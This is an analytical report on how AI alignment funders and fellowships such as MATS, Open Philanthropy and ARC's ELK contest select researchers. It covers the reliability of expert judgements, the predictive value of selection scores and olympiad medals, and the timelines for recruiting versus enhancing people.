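Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four reviewers, who scored it alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, reviewers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. In a bell-curve model, that corresponds to a reliability of about 0.09, almost the same as for individual NIH reviewers. Each comparison was between proposals that answered the same question, which may have made them unusually hard to tell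 apart.

Here too, discussion did little to increase agreement with people outside the conversation. Afterwards, researchers agreed with the pair who had talked separately on 49% of all judgements. Agreement rose only where researchers said they were strongly confident, from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues studied transcripts of the discussions and attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on new problems, and 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable. In another 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal.

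To build a test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. They estimated from the 85 pairs they could check that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. This estimate covers only pairs in which a researcher saw a clear winner, but funders also have to choose between proposals when there isn't one.

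The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the chosen answers 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs. The other models did no better than chance. One reason for these weak results is that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told them not to. Baig and colleagues also found that Fable 5's agreement rose when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at a low effort setting to 60% at the highest.

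AI models do far better when research has a measurable result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts on eight AI research problems with scored outcomes.

### Agreement and being right

When a model disagrees with the researchers in TASTE, the test cannot show whether the model or the researchers judged better, because nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones succeed. Carrying them out would answer only part of the question, since a project can achieve its own goals and still contribute nothing to making advanced AI safe.

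Agreement puts an upper limit on how often experts can be right. When two researchers disagree about which of two proposals is better, one of them is wrong. At 77% agreement they disagree on 23 pairs in 100, so even if they are right every time they agree, they average at most 88.5% correct. At the original 53%, they could average at most 76.5%. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two researchers who learned the same mistaken theory could agree on every pair and be wrong about all of them. The ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they may well share some assumptions.

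A reader commenting on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. With a day for each proposal, the researchers would probably misread fewer of them, but they might still have different expectations about future AI systems.

### How a noisy criterion limits any marker

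This uncertainty affects every marker in the earlier sections. To show that olympiad medals or work trials predict good alignment research, a funder must first decide which alignment research was good. Errors in that decision weaken the correlation that the funder will observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the criterion).

Psychologists apply the same correction to supervisors' ratings, but in the other direction. Suppose a marker has a true correlation of 0.5 with research quality, which would be impressive for anything measured early in a career. The table shows the correlation a funder would observe under different criteria, and how many people it would have to follow for an 80% chance of detecting any link.

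| How the funder judges the later research | Reliability | Highest correlation a perfect marker could show | What this marker would show | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quick opinion, as in TASTE before discussion | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.15 | about 350 |
| One typical grant review | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | about 120 |
| The average of four grant reviews | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.38 | about 53 |
| A judgement without random error | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | about 29 |

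The first row may be too pessimistic, because reviewers of a finished paper can see its results, while the TASTE researchers saw only plans. Still, a funder that relies on one person's impression could follow 100 fellows for years and conclude that a good marker is worthless. Paying four people to judge each fellow's work independently would cut the number of fellows needed by more than half.

Averaging more reviews cancels out only the errors on which reviewers differ. If the whole field overrates a fashionable approach, the average of 14 reviews will overrate it too, and more consistently than a single review would. Shared errors can also make a predictor look more accurate than it is. If a fellowship mentor picks an applicant whose views they like, and a like-minded colleague later praises the applicant's work, the pick and the praise will correlate whether or not the work is good.

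A funder can test whether a marker predicts good alignment research only as well as people can recognise such research. The marker may be better than such a test can show. Olympiad scores predict papers and prizes in mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, and the same ability may be just as useful in alignment. A funder who relies on this is assuming that the evidence from mathematics carries over to alignment, and Yudkowsky's doubt about "legible geniuses" is about that assumption.

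## Trials and fellowships run by alignment funders

An *alignment funder* is a foundation, fund or programme that pays people to do alignment research. It has to choose people years before anyone can say whose research was good. Some funders ask candidates to do the job for a while before deciding. Others run fellowships, which serve as long trials because funders see several months of each person's work. A few have published figures on how they choose.

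### A three-month trial for analysts

In February 2018 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety among other causes and is now called Coefficient Giving, advertised for generalist research analysts rather than alignment researchers. The hiring round ended in a long paid trial, in which nearly everyone did a large project on the likely impact of the foundation's work on farm animal welfare. In *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, Luke Muehlhauser wrote candidly about what went wrong in the round.

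Applicants went through a résumé screen, three remote work tests and an interview before the trial. Muehlhauser gives no total for applicants, but does give these numbers:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Very strong résumé and apparent agreement with the foundation's aims | more than 100 |
| Best results on the work tests | 58 |
| Invited to the trial | 17 |
| Took part in the trial | 12 |
| Hired after the trial | 4 |
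| Hired without a trial | 1 |

The foundation paid candidates for the work tests. People in the trial received a salary and health insurance, and those who got no offer received three months' severance. Fewer than 1% of applicants said they were withdrawing, so the process deterred fewer people than the foundation had feared. That figure doesn't count people who saw the advertisement and never applied.

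In most cases the staff did not have a good idea of who would suit the job until about two months into the trial, and Muehlhauser doubted that they could have known much sooner than four to six weeks in. Much of the work was new to the foundation, so nobody could show the candidates a finished example. The work tests that came from the charity evaluator GiveWell were fair and reliable but not much like the job. A new test imitating a grant evaluation was closer to the job but seemed to favour people who already knew certain ideas. Candidates also found the trial more stressful than the foundation had expected, and it planned to run fewer trials at a time and fit each one to the person.

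Luck could explain some of the delay. Suppose that one week of a person's work correlates at only 0.1 with any other week, because so much depends on the task. One week would then correlate at 0.32 with the person's long-run performance, four weeks at 0.55 and twelve weeks at 0.76. A real trial would predict less accurately, since the candidates are still learning and the people judging them make mistakes.

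Muehlhauser reports no correlation between early scores and trial results. If the tests had separated the 12 candidates well, the staff would probably not have needed two months. But all 12 had done well on the tests, so their scores covered a narrow range. The foundation also hired one outstanding scorer directly, whose results would have been among the most informative in any comparison. Muehlhauser suspects several people the foundation turned down could excel there.

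### Correlations from four and six people

The Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity, used a shorter version of this process to look for a research analyst and an operations analyst. It received 66 applications. Candidates filled in a 13-question form and took a 40-minute test of general mental ability, then did work tests and two interviews. Four reached the last stage, a trial week. Two of them got offers and a third got a longer trial. The round took about 400 hours of staff time.

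A reader asked whether the rest of the process could have predicted candidates' scores on the ability test, and the foundation published the correlations. The last column of the table adds a 95% confidence interval for each correlation.

| Post | Ability test compared with | People | Correlation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research analyst | Form, CV and work tests | 9 | 0.13 | −0.58 to 0.73 |
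| Research analyst | The same plus interviews | 6 | 0.19 | −0.73 to 0.87 |
| Operations analyst | Form, CV and work test | 7 | 0.70 | −0.11 to 0.95 |
| Operations analyst | The same plus interviews | 4 | 0.79 | −0.71 to almost 1 |

These results are not enough to show that the ability test is redundant for operations staff but adds something new for researchers. If two measures are unrelated and follow bell curves, a sample of four people is equally likely to give any correlation from −1 to 1, so a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.79 would occur 21% of the time.

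The candidates in the table had already passed a first stage that counted the ability test, so their results have the same selection bias as those of admitted students, which larger samples would not remove. That bias may explain why research candidates with better application forms did worse on the work test (a correlation of −0.51). More importantly, the figures only compare one test with another, and the foundation said it could not tell how well any of its measures predicted job performance. It would need to follow about 85 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with performance, which would take more than 40 rounds at two hires per round.

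The foundation found the trial week very useful and considered letting candidates choose between a one-week and a four-week trial, though few people with jobs could take four weeks off for an even chance of an offer.

### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship that pairs people who want to do AI safety research with experienced mentors. It has enough applicants for more serious statistics. *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026) summarises 31 analyses of the programme's application data. The analyses are unsigned and appear on a separate website from the programme's own.

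MATS received 2,210 completed applications for its tenth cohort, in summer 2026, and made about 120 offers, according to its *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The acceptance rate was 5.4%, down from a third in summer 2022.

Selection had three stages. In the first, a language model screened out people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. In the second, language models scored each remaining applicant's materials. For applicants who wanted to do experimental research, research skills made up 50% of the composite score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. About 600 people went on to the third stage, in which they applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

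MATS selects much less strictly once it has seen fellows work. Fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS's *Autumn 2026* page gives a recent acceptance rate of roughly 80%. MATS therefore does most of its selecting before fellows start, when it knows least about them. Some weaker fellows may not apply for the extension, in which case this stage filters out more people than the acceptance rate suggests.

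### Whether the scores predicted good work

MATS uses a commercial coding test called CodeSignal, and applicants to cohorts 7 to 9 all took the same version. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that in those cohorts, a randomly chosen accepted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. Among the 198 fellows with both a test score and a later mentor rating, the correlations between the two were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS concludes that the test predicts admission but not performance, and recommends dropping it or giving it less weight.

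The recommendation may be right, but the evidence for it covers only people who got in. The gap between accepted and rejected applicants implies that test scores correlated at about 0.43 with the programme's overall judgement of an applicant. If this judgement had a validity of 0.5 and the coding test had a validity of 0.2 among all applicants, the test's validity among fellows would be only about 0.03 after MATS admitted the top tenth. So the test seems to be no use for choosing among people good enough to get in, but it could still help to screen out weak applicants.

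MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used everything in the application that could be scored, including education, background and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' ratings of qualities such as research independence. In a small group, even random numbers will seem to explain some of the variation. The last two columns of the table adjust for this, assuming that the model for cohort 7 used five measures and the models for the other two cohorts used nine each.

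| Cohort | Fellows | Variation in ratings explained | What random numbers would explain | Explained after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% | 9% | none |
| 8 | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

The adjusted figures for cohorts 8 and 9 correspond to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.3, which are respectable compared with those of the hiring methods psychologists have studied. The improvement after cohort 7 suggests that the reviewers' ratings were informative. But no single measure predicted strongly in all three cohorts, and a formula fitted to one cohort would do worse on the next. MATS describes fine ranking within the top fifth as largely guesswork.

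The ratings are also an imperfect criterion. Mentors score fellows on skill in their field, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that fellows who score well on one usually score well on all four, and that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation. Mentors also chose these fellows, so they may not be neutral judges.

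The ratings also can't show whether fellows are getting better. The average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four cohorts, according to MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, but mentors may compare each fellow with the last one they had. Staff and a critic who hires in the field disagree about whether fellows have improved, mainly because they differ on what a good fellow is. Staff believe the standard has risen with every programme. The critic believes the typical fellow has got worse, because many can no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

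One of the two tests closest to research itself is a five-hour engineering task that Anthropic and OpenAI set for some applicants to the group they jointly run within MATS. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the composite score and the task result among the 87 applicants who finished it. These people were about the top 4% of applicants. If they had been selected on the composite alone, a correlation of 0.3 in the whole pool would have shrunk to roughly 0.1 among them, which is too small to detect with 87 people.

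The other test asks applicants to judge a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took it. Of those with the highest grade, 47% were ranked by at least one mentor, compared with 12% of those with the lowest. Part of this link is automatic, because mentors chose to use the test and could see how people did. But scores on it were unrelated to the composite (a correlation of 0.03), so the test measured something the composite did not. It is unknown whether that was research taste, since these people have not had time to produce research. The 24 applicants whom graders flagged for misusing AI tools had an average score as high as that of the people with the top grade.

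### From selection scores to publications

MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* is the closest published link between an alignment programme's selection data and later research. It used the same application measures to model which fellows would later publish. In random pairs of one fellow who published and one who did not, the model gave the higher score to the fellow who published 72% to 78% of the time across four cohorts.

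The published results are no better than chance would produce. The analysts tested each model on the same fellows they had used to build it, and the cohorts contained only 42, 26, 21 and 87 people. With groups that small, models built on five to nine random measures would reach roughly 71%, 78%, 90% and 75%. MATS warns that its figures are probably optimistic, and they may contain no information.

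Reviewers' ratings of an applicant's publication record look more promising than the other measures, having contributed most to the forecast in cohorts 8 and 9. This would be unsurprising, since people who have published before tend to publish again, and it would not help a funder much in judging applicants who have never had the chance to publish.

Even a good forecast of who will publish would not measure the quality of their work. Publication rates also depend on how long ago people attended. The ninth cohort had finished about six months earlier, and only 14% of its members had published, compared with 62% of people who last attended in the sixth cohort.

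Attempts at prediction have been no more successful in a larger field. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied American students training as both doctors and scientists. Nothing in their applications predicted how they performed in the programme or how much research they later did, even when the researchers compared only the top and bottom fifths of students. These students had also all passed a demanding selection.

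### What fellowships cost, and where fellows go

Ryan Kidd, raising money for MATS's 2026 programmes, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* gives the terms for fellows. The Anthropic Fellows Program is more generous. It pays $3,850 a week, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, and Anthropic gives the program's computing budget and results.

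| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks (autumn 2026) | 4 months |
| Pay | $5,000 a month | $3,850 a week |
| Computing | $8,000 a month | about $15,000 a month |
| Acceptance rate | 5.4% (summer 2026) | not published |
| Reported outcome | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in the field | over 65% published work from the fellowship, and over 35% joined Anthropic |

Pay and computing for one Anthropic fellow come to about $127,000, not counting the mentors' time. Anthropic says it cares much more about whether applicants can carry out research than about credentials, and it does not require a doctorate or earlier papers. Mentors propose the projects and fellows choose among them, so a paper's success may be due as much to the mentor's idea as to the fellow.

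More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025. Anthropic watches each fellow work for four months before deciding whether to hire them, and it has hired over a third. Open Philanthropy hired a third of its trial candidates. Both hiring rates also depend on how many posts were open and which people wanted them, so they are a poor measure of how many were good enough.

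The 75% for MATS comes from the programme's website, which also gives totals of more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations. Kidd had reported that 80% of those who attended before 2025 worked on AI safety and that 10% had founded AI safety organisations or teams, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Working on AI safety is a modest criterion for people who applied to an AI safety fellowship. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three alumni who were working on making AI more capable.

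These averages don't describe exceptional research. In a comment on *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, a member of the team thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows accounted for most of the impact. If so, it matters to funders whether the application scores identified those few people, but nobody has published evidence on this.

### A prize for finding researchers

An open contest lets a funder see people's work before admitting or employing them. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit, offered prizes for ideas on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, ARC ran the contest mostly to find people it might hire.

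Contestants did much the same work as ARC's researchers. They read a long report, proposed a way of training the system, and tried to foresee when it would fail. ARC could then look for a counterexample. This let the judges rely less on taste, because a clear counterexample shows that a proposal fails, whatever the judge thinks of its author. A rule of thumb at the time was that someone with a technical degree and no background in alignment was probably a good fit if they could produce a decent proposal after about 30 hours.

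*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) ELK contest drew 30 proposals from 25 people and paid out $70,000. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Several entries contained ideas new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

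That overlap reflects well on the contestants, since outsiders had reached the same ideas as the specialists in a few weeks. It also limits what the contest could measure. When many people reach the same idea, judges have little basis for ranking them, as with pupils who all get full marks on an easy test.

ARC had two researchers at the time and hoped to add one or two, according to *ARC is hiring*. One prize winner, Jacob Hilton, won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000. A later notice, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, lists him as one of three permanent members of the theory team. If Hilton was the only hire, the prizes cost $274,000 per hire. That is a high price for advertising a job, though it would be modest if ARC would otherwise have missed him, which is not clear. The contest could also find only people who heard about it and had 30 hours to spare.

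### Selection, training and a known name

The alumni figures combine the ability that fellows arrived with, what the programme taught them and the weight its name carries with employers.

MATS surveyed its former fellows in 2025 and received 123 replies. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 people mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The last three mostly help people get noticed. The people who replied were probably more successful than those who did not, and few people can know how their career would have gone without the programme.

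Connections also affect who gets in. Applicants with a reference from an AI safety organisation were more likely to be ranked by a MATS mentor, and this kind of reference made the most difference. Using the one cohort with suitable data, MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that such references predicted how well fellows did only modestly, and that other parts of the application explained most of the link. The referee's affiliation may therefore count for more in admission than it should.

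At Open Philanthropy, 90% of the 58 best performers on the work tests had heard about the job through several of the foundation's existing networks, and none through cold outreach. The graders did not know whose work they were reading, so favouritism in marking cannot explain this. But Muehlhauser does not report how common such connections were among all applicants, so the 90% does not show that connections predicted performance. The share could have been just as high in the whole pool.

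Personal encouragement may have mattered more. Muehlhauser thought that 26% of those 58 people might well not have applied without it, and that the same was true of 7 of the 17 invited to the trial and 3 of the 5 hired. A funder that waits for applications can miss strong candidates before it looks at any scores, and one that relies on people it knows will keep missing candidates outside its network.

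### The missing study

To separate these explanations, a funder could score all its applicants and keep the scores, admit some people near the cut-off by lottery, and follow everyone, including those it rejected. Medical researchers have used this design for decades.

A programme the size of MATS, with 2,200 applicants and 120 places, could admit the top 80 outright and fill the remaining 40 places by lottery from the next 80. It would lose very little by doing this if ranking among strong applicants is mostly guesswork. Several years later, experienced researchers would judge everyone's work without knowing who wrote it, how the person had scored or whether they had been a fellow.

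| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Rejected applicants with high scores and with low scores | Whether the scores predict research when the programme has not helped anyone |
| Lottery winners and losers | What the programme adds through training, money and its name together |
| The best researchers from the whole pool, admitted and rejected | Coverage, which no alignment programme has measured |

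The second comparison could also help separate the effect of training from that of reputation. If lottery winners get better jobs than losers but their anonymous papers are no better, the programme's name or connections probably made the difference. To isolate the effect of money, the programme could give some losers the same stipend without a mentor or title.

One lottery, with 40 winners and 40 losers, would be too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 31 percentage points in an outcome that half of them reach, such as having a research job. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, so nine lotteries would take three years, and could detect a difference of about 10 points. Showing that a fellowship raises the chance of exceptional research from 2% to 4% would require about 1,140 people in each group, or nearly ten years of lotteries. Testing the scores would be quicker,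 because every applicant counts towards that comparison.

A weaker version of this comparison could use a waiting list instead of a lottery. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026. Whether they get in depends largely on how many others turn down their offers, so those who just got a place should be very similar to those who just missed one.

MATS could start tracking its rejected applicants now. It has 4,812 completed applications from cohorts 6 to 9, some from people who applied more than once. Papers and jobs are mostly public, and Deedy Das has used AI agents to trace thousands of olympiad medallists. A similar search would show how many of the field's best young researchers MATS had turned away.

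## What an alignment funder could expect from these markers

Nobody has tracked the people alignment programmes rejected, so a funder has to estimate the results of its selection from published hit rates and guesses. Olympiad gold medals have the best-documented hit rate for exceptional research, and a work trial is an obvious next step for medallists who might change fields.

### A gold medal followed by a trial

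The IMO awards about 50 golds a year, so twenty years produce about 1,000 gold medallists, or slightly fewer because some people win twice. About 18 of them would reach the level of a major scientific prize at the rate of one in 56 that Agarwal and colleagues found. Suppose a funder puts all 1,000 through a trial that passes half of those 18 and 5% of everyone else (both pass rates are invented).

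| | Future prize level | Others | Total | Chance for each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold medallists | 18 | 982 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Those who pass the trial | 9 | 49 | 58 | 15% |

A medallist's odds of winning a prize start at 1 to 55. Future prize winners pass the trial ten times as often as other people, so passing raises the odds to 10 to 55, or a 15% chance. A funder that backs four medallists who pass has about an even chance of including a future winner. Without the trial, it would have to back 39 medallists for the same chance.

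Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Assumption | People who pass | Future winners among them | Chance for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 58 | 9 | 15% |
| The trial passes 10% of the others | 107 | 9 | 8% |
| The trial passes 20% of the others | 205 | 9 | 4% |
| The trial passes a quarter of future winners | 54 | 4 or 5 | 8% |
| The trial passes 80% of future winners | 63 | 14 | 23% |
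| One medallist in 120 reaches prize level | 54 | 4 | 8% |
| Three medallists in 100 reach prize level | 64 | 15 | 24% |

The original assumptions describe a remarkably good trial. In a bell-curve model, its results would have to correlate at about 0.64 with later research among gold medallists. That is higher than Sackett and colleagues' estimate for any single hiring method, and slightly higher than the 0.61 they give for six methods combined. If the trial predicted research only as well as an ordinary work sample predicts job ratings (0.33), the 58 medallists who did best in it would include about four future winners, and each would have about a 6.5% chance of being one. If it predicted as well as a structured interview does (0.42), the chance would be about 8.5%. A funder would do better to plan on 5% to 10% than on 15%.

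Most medallists will also turn down a trial. If one in ten accepts and the trial is as good as assumed, about six people will pass, and the chance that at least one of them is a future winner is 59%. That chance could be lower, because medallists whose research is going well have the least reason to leave it.

MATS reported a cost of $40,800 for each additional fellow. At that rate, trials for all 1,000 medallists would cost about $41 million, or $4.6 million for each future winner who passes. Colbourn proposed paying one famous person a similar amount, $5 million, for a year. The trials would cost less if the funder could end the weakest ones early.

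### Researchers who never won a medal

A funder that used only this route would miss nearly all of the people it wanted. How many it missed would depend on what counts as success.

| Later success | Share with an olympiad record | Share left if the trial passes half |
|---|---|---|
| Major scientific prizes, 2010–2023 | 5% (contestants in five olympiads) | 2.5% |
| Mathematics prizes, 2010–2023 | 12.6% (IMO contestants) | 6.3% |
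| Fields Medals, 1994–2018 | 38% (IMO gold medallists) | 19% |

The first two rows are generous, because they include contestants who didn't win gold.

Starting from a larger group would find more future winners, but they would be a much smaller share of the people selected. The ten leading universities in the study had 813,481 alumni, about 196 of whom won major prizes. If all of them could take the assumed trial, 98 winners and about 40,700 others would pass. A second trial, equally good and independent of the first, would leave 49 winners among roughly 2,080 people, or 2.4%. Each of these people would be only slightly more likely to win a major prize than a gold medallist who had taken neither trial. But the funder would have found about five times as many future winners as it did through medals, partly because the alumni enrolled over three decades instead of two.

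Nobody can run months-long trials for 800,000 people, so the first stage would have to be something cheap and open to anyone, such as a published problem. ARC's prize contest worked this way, although on a tiny scale.

### Whether success elsewhere carries over

These calculations forecast prizes in established sciences, but a funder wants good alignment research. If only a third of prize-level researchers could do equally good work on alignment, the 15% would fall to 5%. Some people who would not win prizes might also do excellent alignment work, which would raise the figure. Nobody has measured either effect.

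In *AGI Ruin*, a list of the ways he expects attempts to control advanced AI to fail, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives reasons to expect little carry-over from success in other fields to alignment. In some fields, people can quickly tell whether a result is good, and so who is a genius. Yudkowsky argues that people who succeed there may do worse without that feedback. He adds that they chose fields where their ability would show, which may not have been where humanity most needed it. He also thinks alignment requires a rare ability to notice fatal difficulties before anyone else points them out. He does not know how to teach this ability, and expects most geniuses to lack it because it is rare.

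He also doubts that funders would recognise good work if they paid for it. In his view the field "does not have a recognition function to distinguish real progress", so a billion dollars would produce mostly noise. This objection applies to any plan to add researchers, even ones with enhanced intelligence.

Yudkowsky concedes that very able people have better odds than a random person, especially if they are in their twenties, genuinely interested and well read. He also imagines a world that handles the problem better than ours, in which half the people heading for string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. So he seems to doubt the judgement and motives of recruits from other fields more than their ability. He would have more hope if funders promised large rewards, paid afterwards, to anyone who produces good work, and separately backed people who seem likely to produce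 it. Funders could pay the rewards without forecasting who will succeed, but they would still need judges who can recognise good work.

The best case for recruiting mathematicians begins with the persistence that research mathematics requires. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes Jacob Tsimerman's training under Peter Sarnak at Princeton. Sarnak would give Tsimerman a very hard problem, Tsimerman would return months later having got nowhere, and Sarnak would give him another. The aim was to learn what makes hard problems hard. Tsimerman and others finished proving one of them, the André–Oort conjecture, in 2021, more than a decade after he started on it. In 2018, before that proof was complete, he and two colleagues used methods from the work to solve a 1970s problem in another area of geometry. Tsimerman thinks contests train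 the same persistence, because contestants spend hours on a problem while "almost certainly stuck". Other mathematicians disagree, because contest problems always have answers.

Tsimerman's career shows that an olympiad medallist can work for years without success, so Yudkowsky's description of quick feedback does not fit the best mathematicians well. But Tsimerman always knew what would count as success, and a mathematician who has written a proof can usually find out whether it is right. In much of alignment, nobody knows what would count as success.

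Recruiters also argue that some alignment problems are math problems. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a mathematician's claim that many unsolved problems in AI safety are "substantively mathematical". Tsimerman hopes mathematicians can prove that complex systems of AI agents will not act in unintended ways. *Math for AI safety* (2026) offers open problems as a way into the field. It also points to a companion collection of computer-checked proofs, which gives verdicts on submitted solutions as well. Those verdicts would give newcomers the clear feedback Yudkowsky says they are used to.

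Before a mathematician can work on an alignment problem, somebody must turn it into a mathematical one without losing what made it matter. In the forum thread *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one person replied that many of the available problems are badly defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agreed. Another commenter recalled that MIRI tried to break alignment into pieces for mathematicians in about 2012 to 2014, and later mostly gave up hope of finishing that programme in time. Mathematical ability therefore seems most likely to carry over once somebody has stated the problem precisely, which may take a different ability. BetaKit reported that when Tsimerman announced his move to OpenAI, the machine-learning professor Luca Ambrogioni compared it to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager".

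The little evidence on whether this ability carries over to other fields comes mostly from fields with good feedback. IMO contestants have won 11 major prizes outside mathematics. Agarwal and colleagues also note that three members of OpenAI's founding team, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, had competed in olympiads. But they were building AI systems, whose performance anyone can test, and we know their names because they succeeded. In ARC's contest, which is closer to alignment, outsiders reached many of the specialists' ideas within weeks, though few went beyond them.

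A direct test would compare the alignment research of medallists with that of equally experienced colleagues, using judges who did not know who had won medals. If 10% of ordinary researchers and 20% of medallists did outstanding work, the study would need about 200 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Deedy Das could trace only 53 medallists to OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and many of them probably do not work on alignment. Some of the medallists' advantage probably carries over to alignment research, but a funder has no data from which to estimate how much.

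### What recruitment cannot supply

Even a perfect search can only find people who already exist. If research ability followed a bell curve, the ablest of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average. A person at 7 would appear about once in 780 billion births. If aligning a superintelligence needs someone like that, no fellowship will find one. People who want to enhance human intelligence think the problem may be that hard. (The figures only illustrate the argument, because nobody can measure ability at such heights and research depends on more than one trait.)

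In the forum thread, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen estimates very roughly that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would still not come close to solving the problem. Benson-Tilsen also doubts that anyone can direct newcomers to the parts that matter. He suggests several explanations, including people's reluctance to live with an unresolved question for years, overconfidence, and too little general intelligence, but does not claim to know which is right. That uncertainty weakens the case for enhancement. More intelligence would directly address the last of these causes, but a more intelligent person could still be overconfident or prefer problems with quick rewards.

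Results from SMPY give the advocates some support. The researchers found no level within the top 1% of ability at age 13 above which extra ability stopped helping. Advocates have to assume that this pattern continues beyond the range of people alive today, and that a method which raises intelligence would also improve research.

Recruiters can reply that the world has barely been searched for talent. Rich countries have 15% of the world's people but 64% of IMO gold medallists. If every country produced people of gold-medal standard at the rich countries' rate, there would be more than four times as many. Few contestants have been women, so the number of people with the ability could be higher still. A high IMO score is also a good marker in poorer countries. According to Agarwal and colleagues, 53% of the top scorers of 2000 from low-income and lower-middle-income countries earned doctorates,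 compared with 0.08% of all Indians.

This reply is strong if alignment needs more people at the highest existing level of ability, but weaker if it needs people above that level. Quadrupling the pool adds many able people but hardly raises the ability of the best person in it. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of four million people would be only about a quarter of a standard deviation better than the best of one million.

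Finding people is also easier than persuading them. The mathematician who started the thread reports convincing about 20 acquaintances that the risk of catastrophe is above 5%, but thinks this worked because they already trusted the person telling them. The mathematician considered recruiting people into alignment much more ambitious than warning them.

### How long each route takes

The routes differ in speed by decades. The times in the table are rough estimates and assume that everything goes well.

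| Route | What has to happen first | Time before useful research |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit a working researcher | Persuasion, reading and a trial | Months to two years |
| Recruit a medallist aged 18 | A degree and research training | Four to eight years |
| Enhance adults | Someone finds a safe and effective method | Unknown |
| Select or edit embryos | Pregnancy, childhood and education | 20 to 25 years after a method is ready |

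Retraining can be quick for someone who already does research. *Math for AI safety* lists a month-long, full-time course in alignment theory for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists.

Forecasts of AI progress make the difference in speed matter more. Jaffe and Sherburn put the results of TasteVal, their test of how well AI models design experiments, into an existing forecasting model. Its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it could be wrong by many years. But if either date is right, a child from an embryo selected today would be one or two years old when superintelligence arrives.

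Embryo selection can therefore help with alignment only if AI progress is very slow or governments stop it for a generation. At least some advocates accept this, and want to halt work on artificial general intelligence in the meantime. A sceptic in the forum thread doubts that enhancement will ever happen, because governments would ban the human experiments it would require. A method that worked on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but nobody yet knows when one will exist.

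The two plans also compete for the same people. Benson-Tilsen invites scientists and mathematicians to work on enhancement, which "can definitely use more brainpower". Anyone who wants to develop enhancement has the same difficulty as an alignment funder in choosing researchers who will make a difference.

### Which human ability needs predicting

People who start alignment research now will work with AI systems that already do much of the job. A funder needs to know which parts of the job still depend on people to decide whom to recruit.

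TasteVal separates the design and interpretation of experiments from the programming. The model under test receives one of eight unpublished AI research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. It describes each experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The first model chooses the next experiment based on that result. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip used to train AI, and last up to 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding model under the same limits. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best human attempt set the standard.

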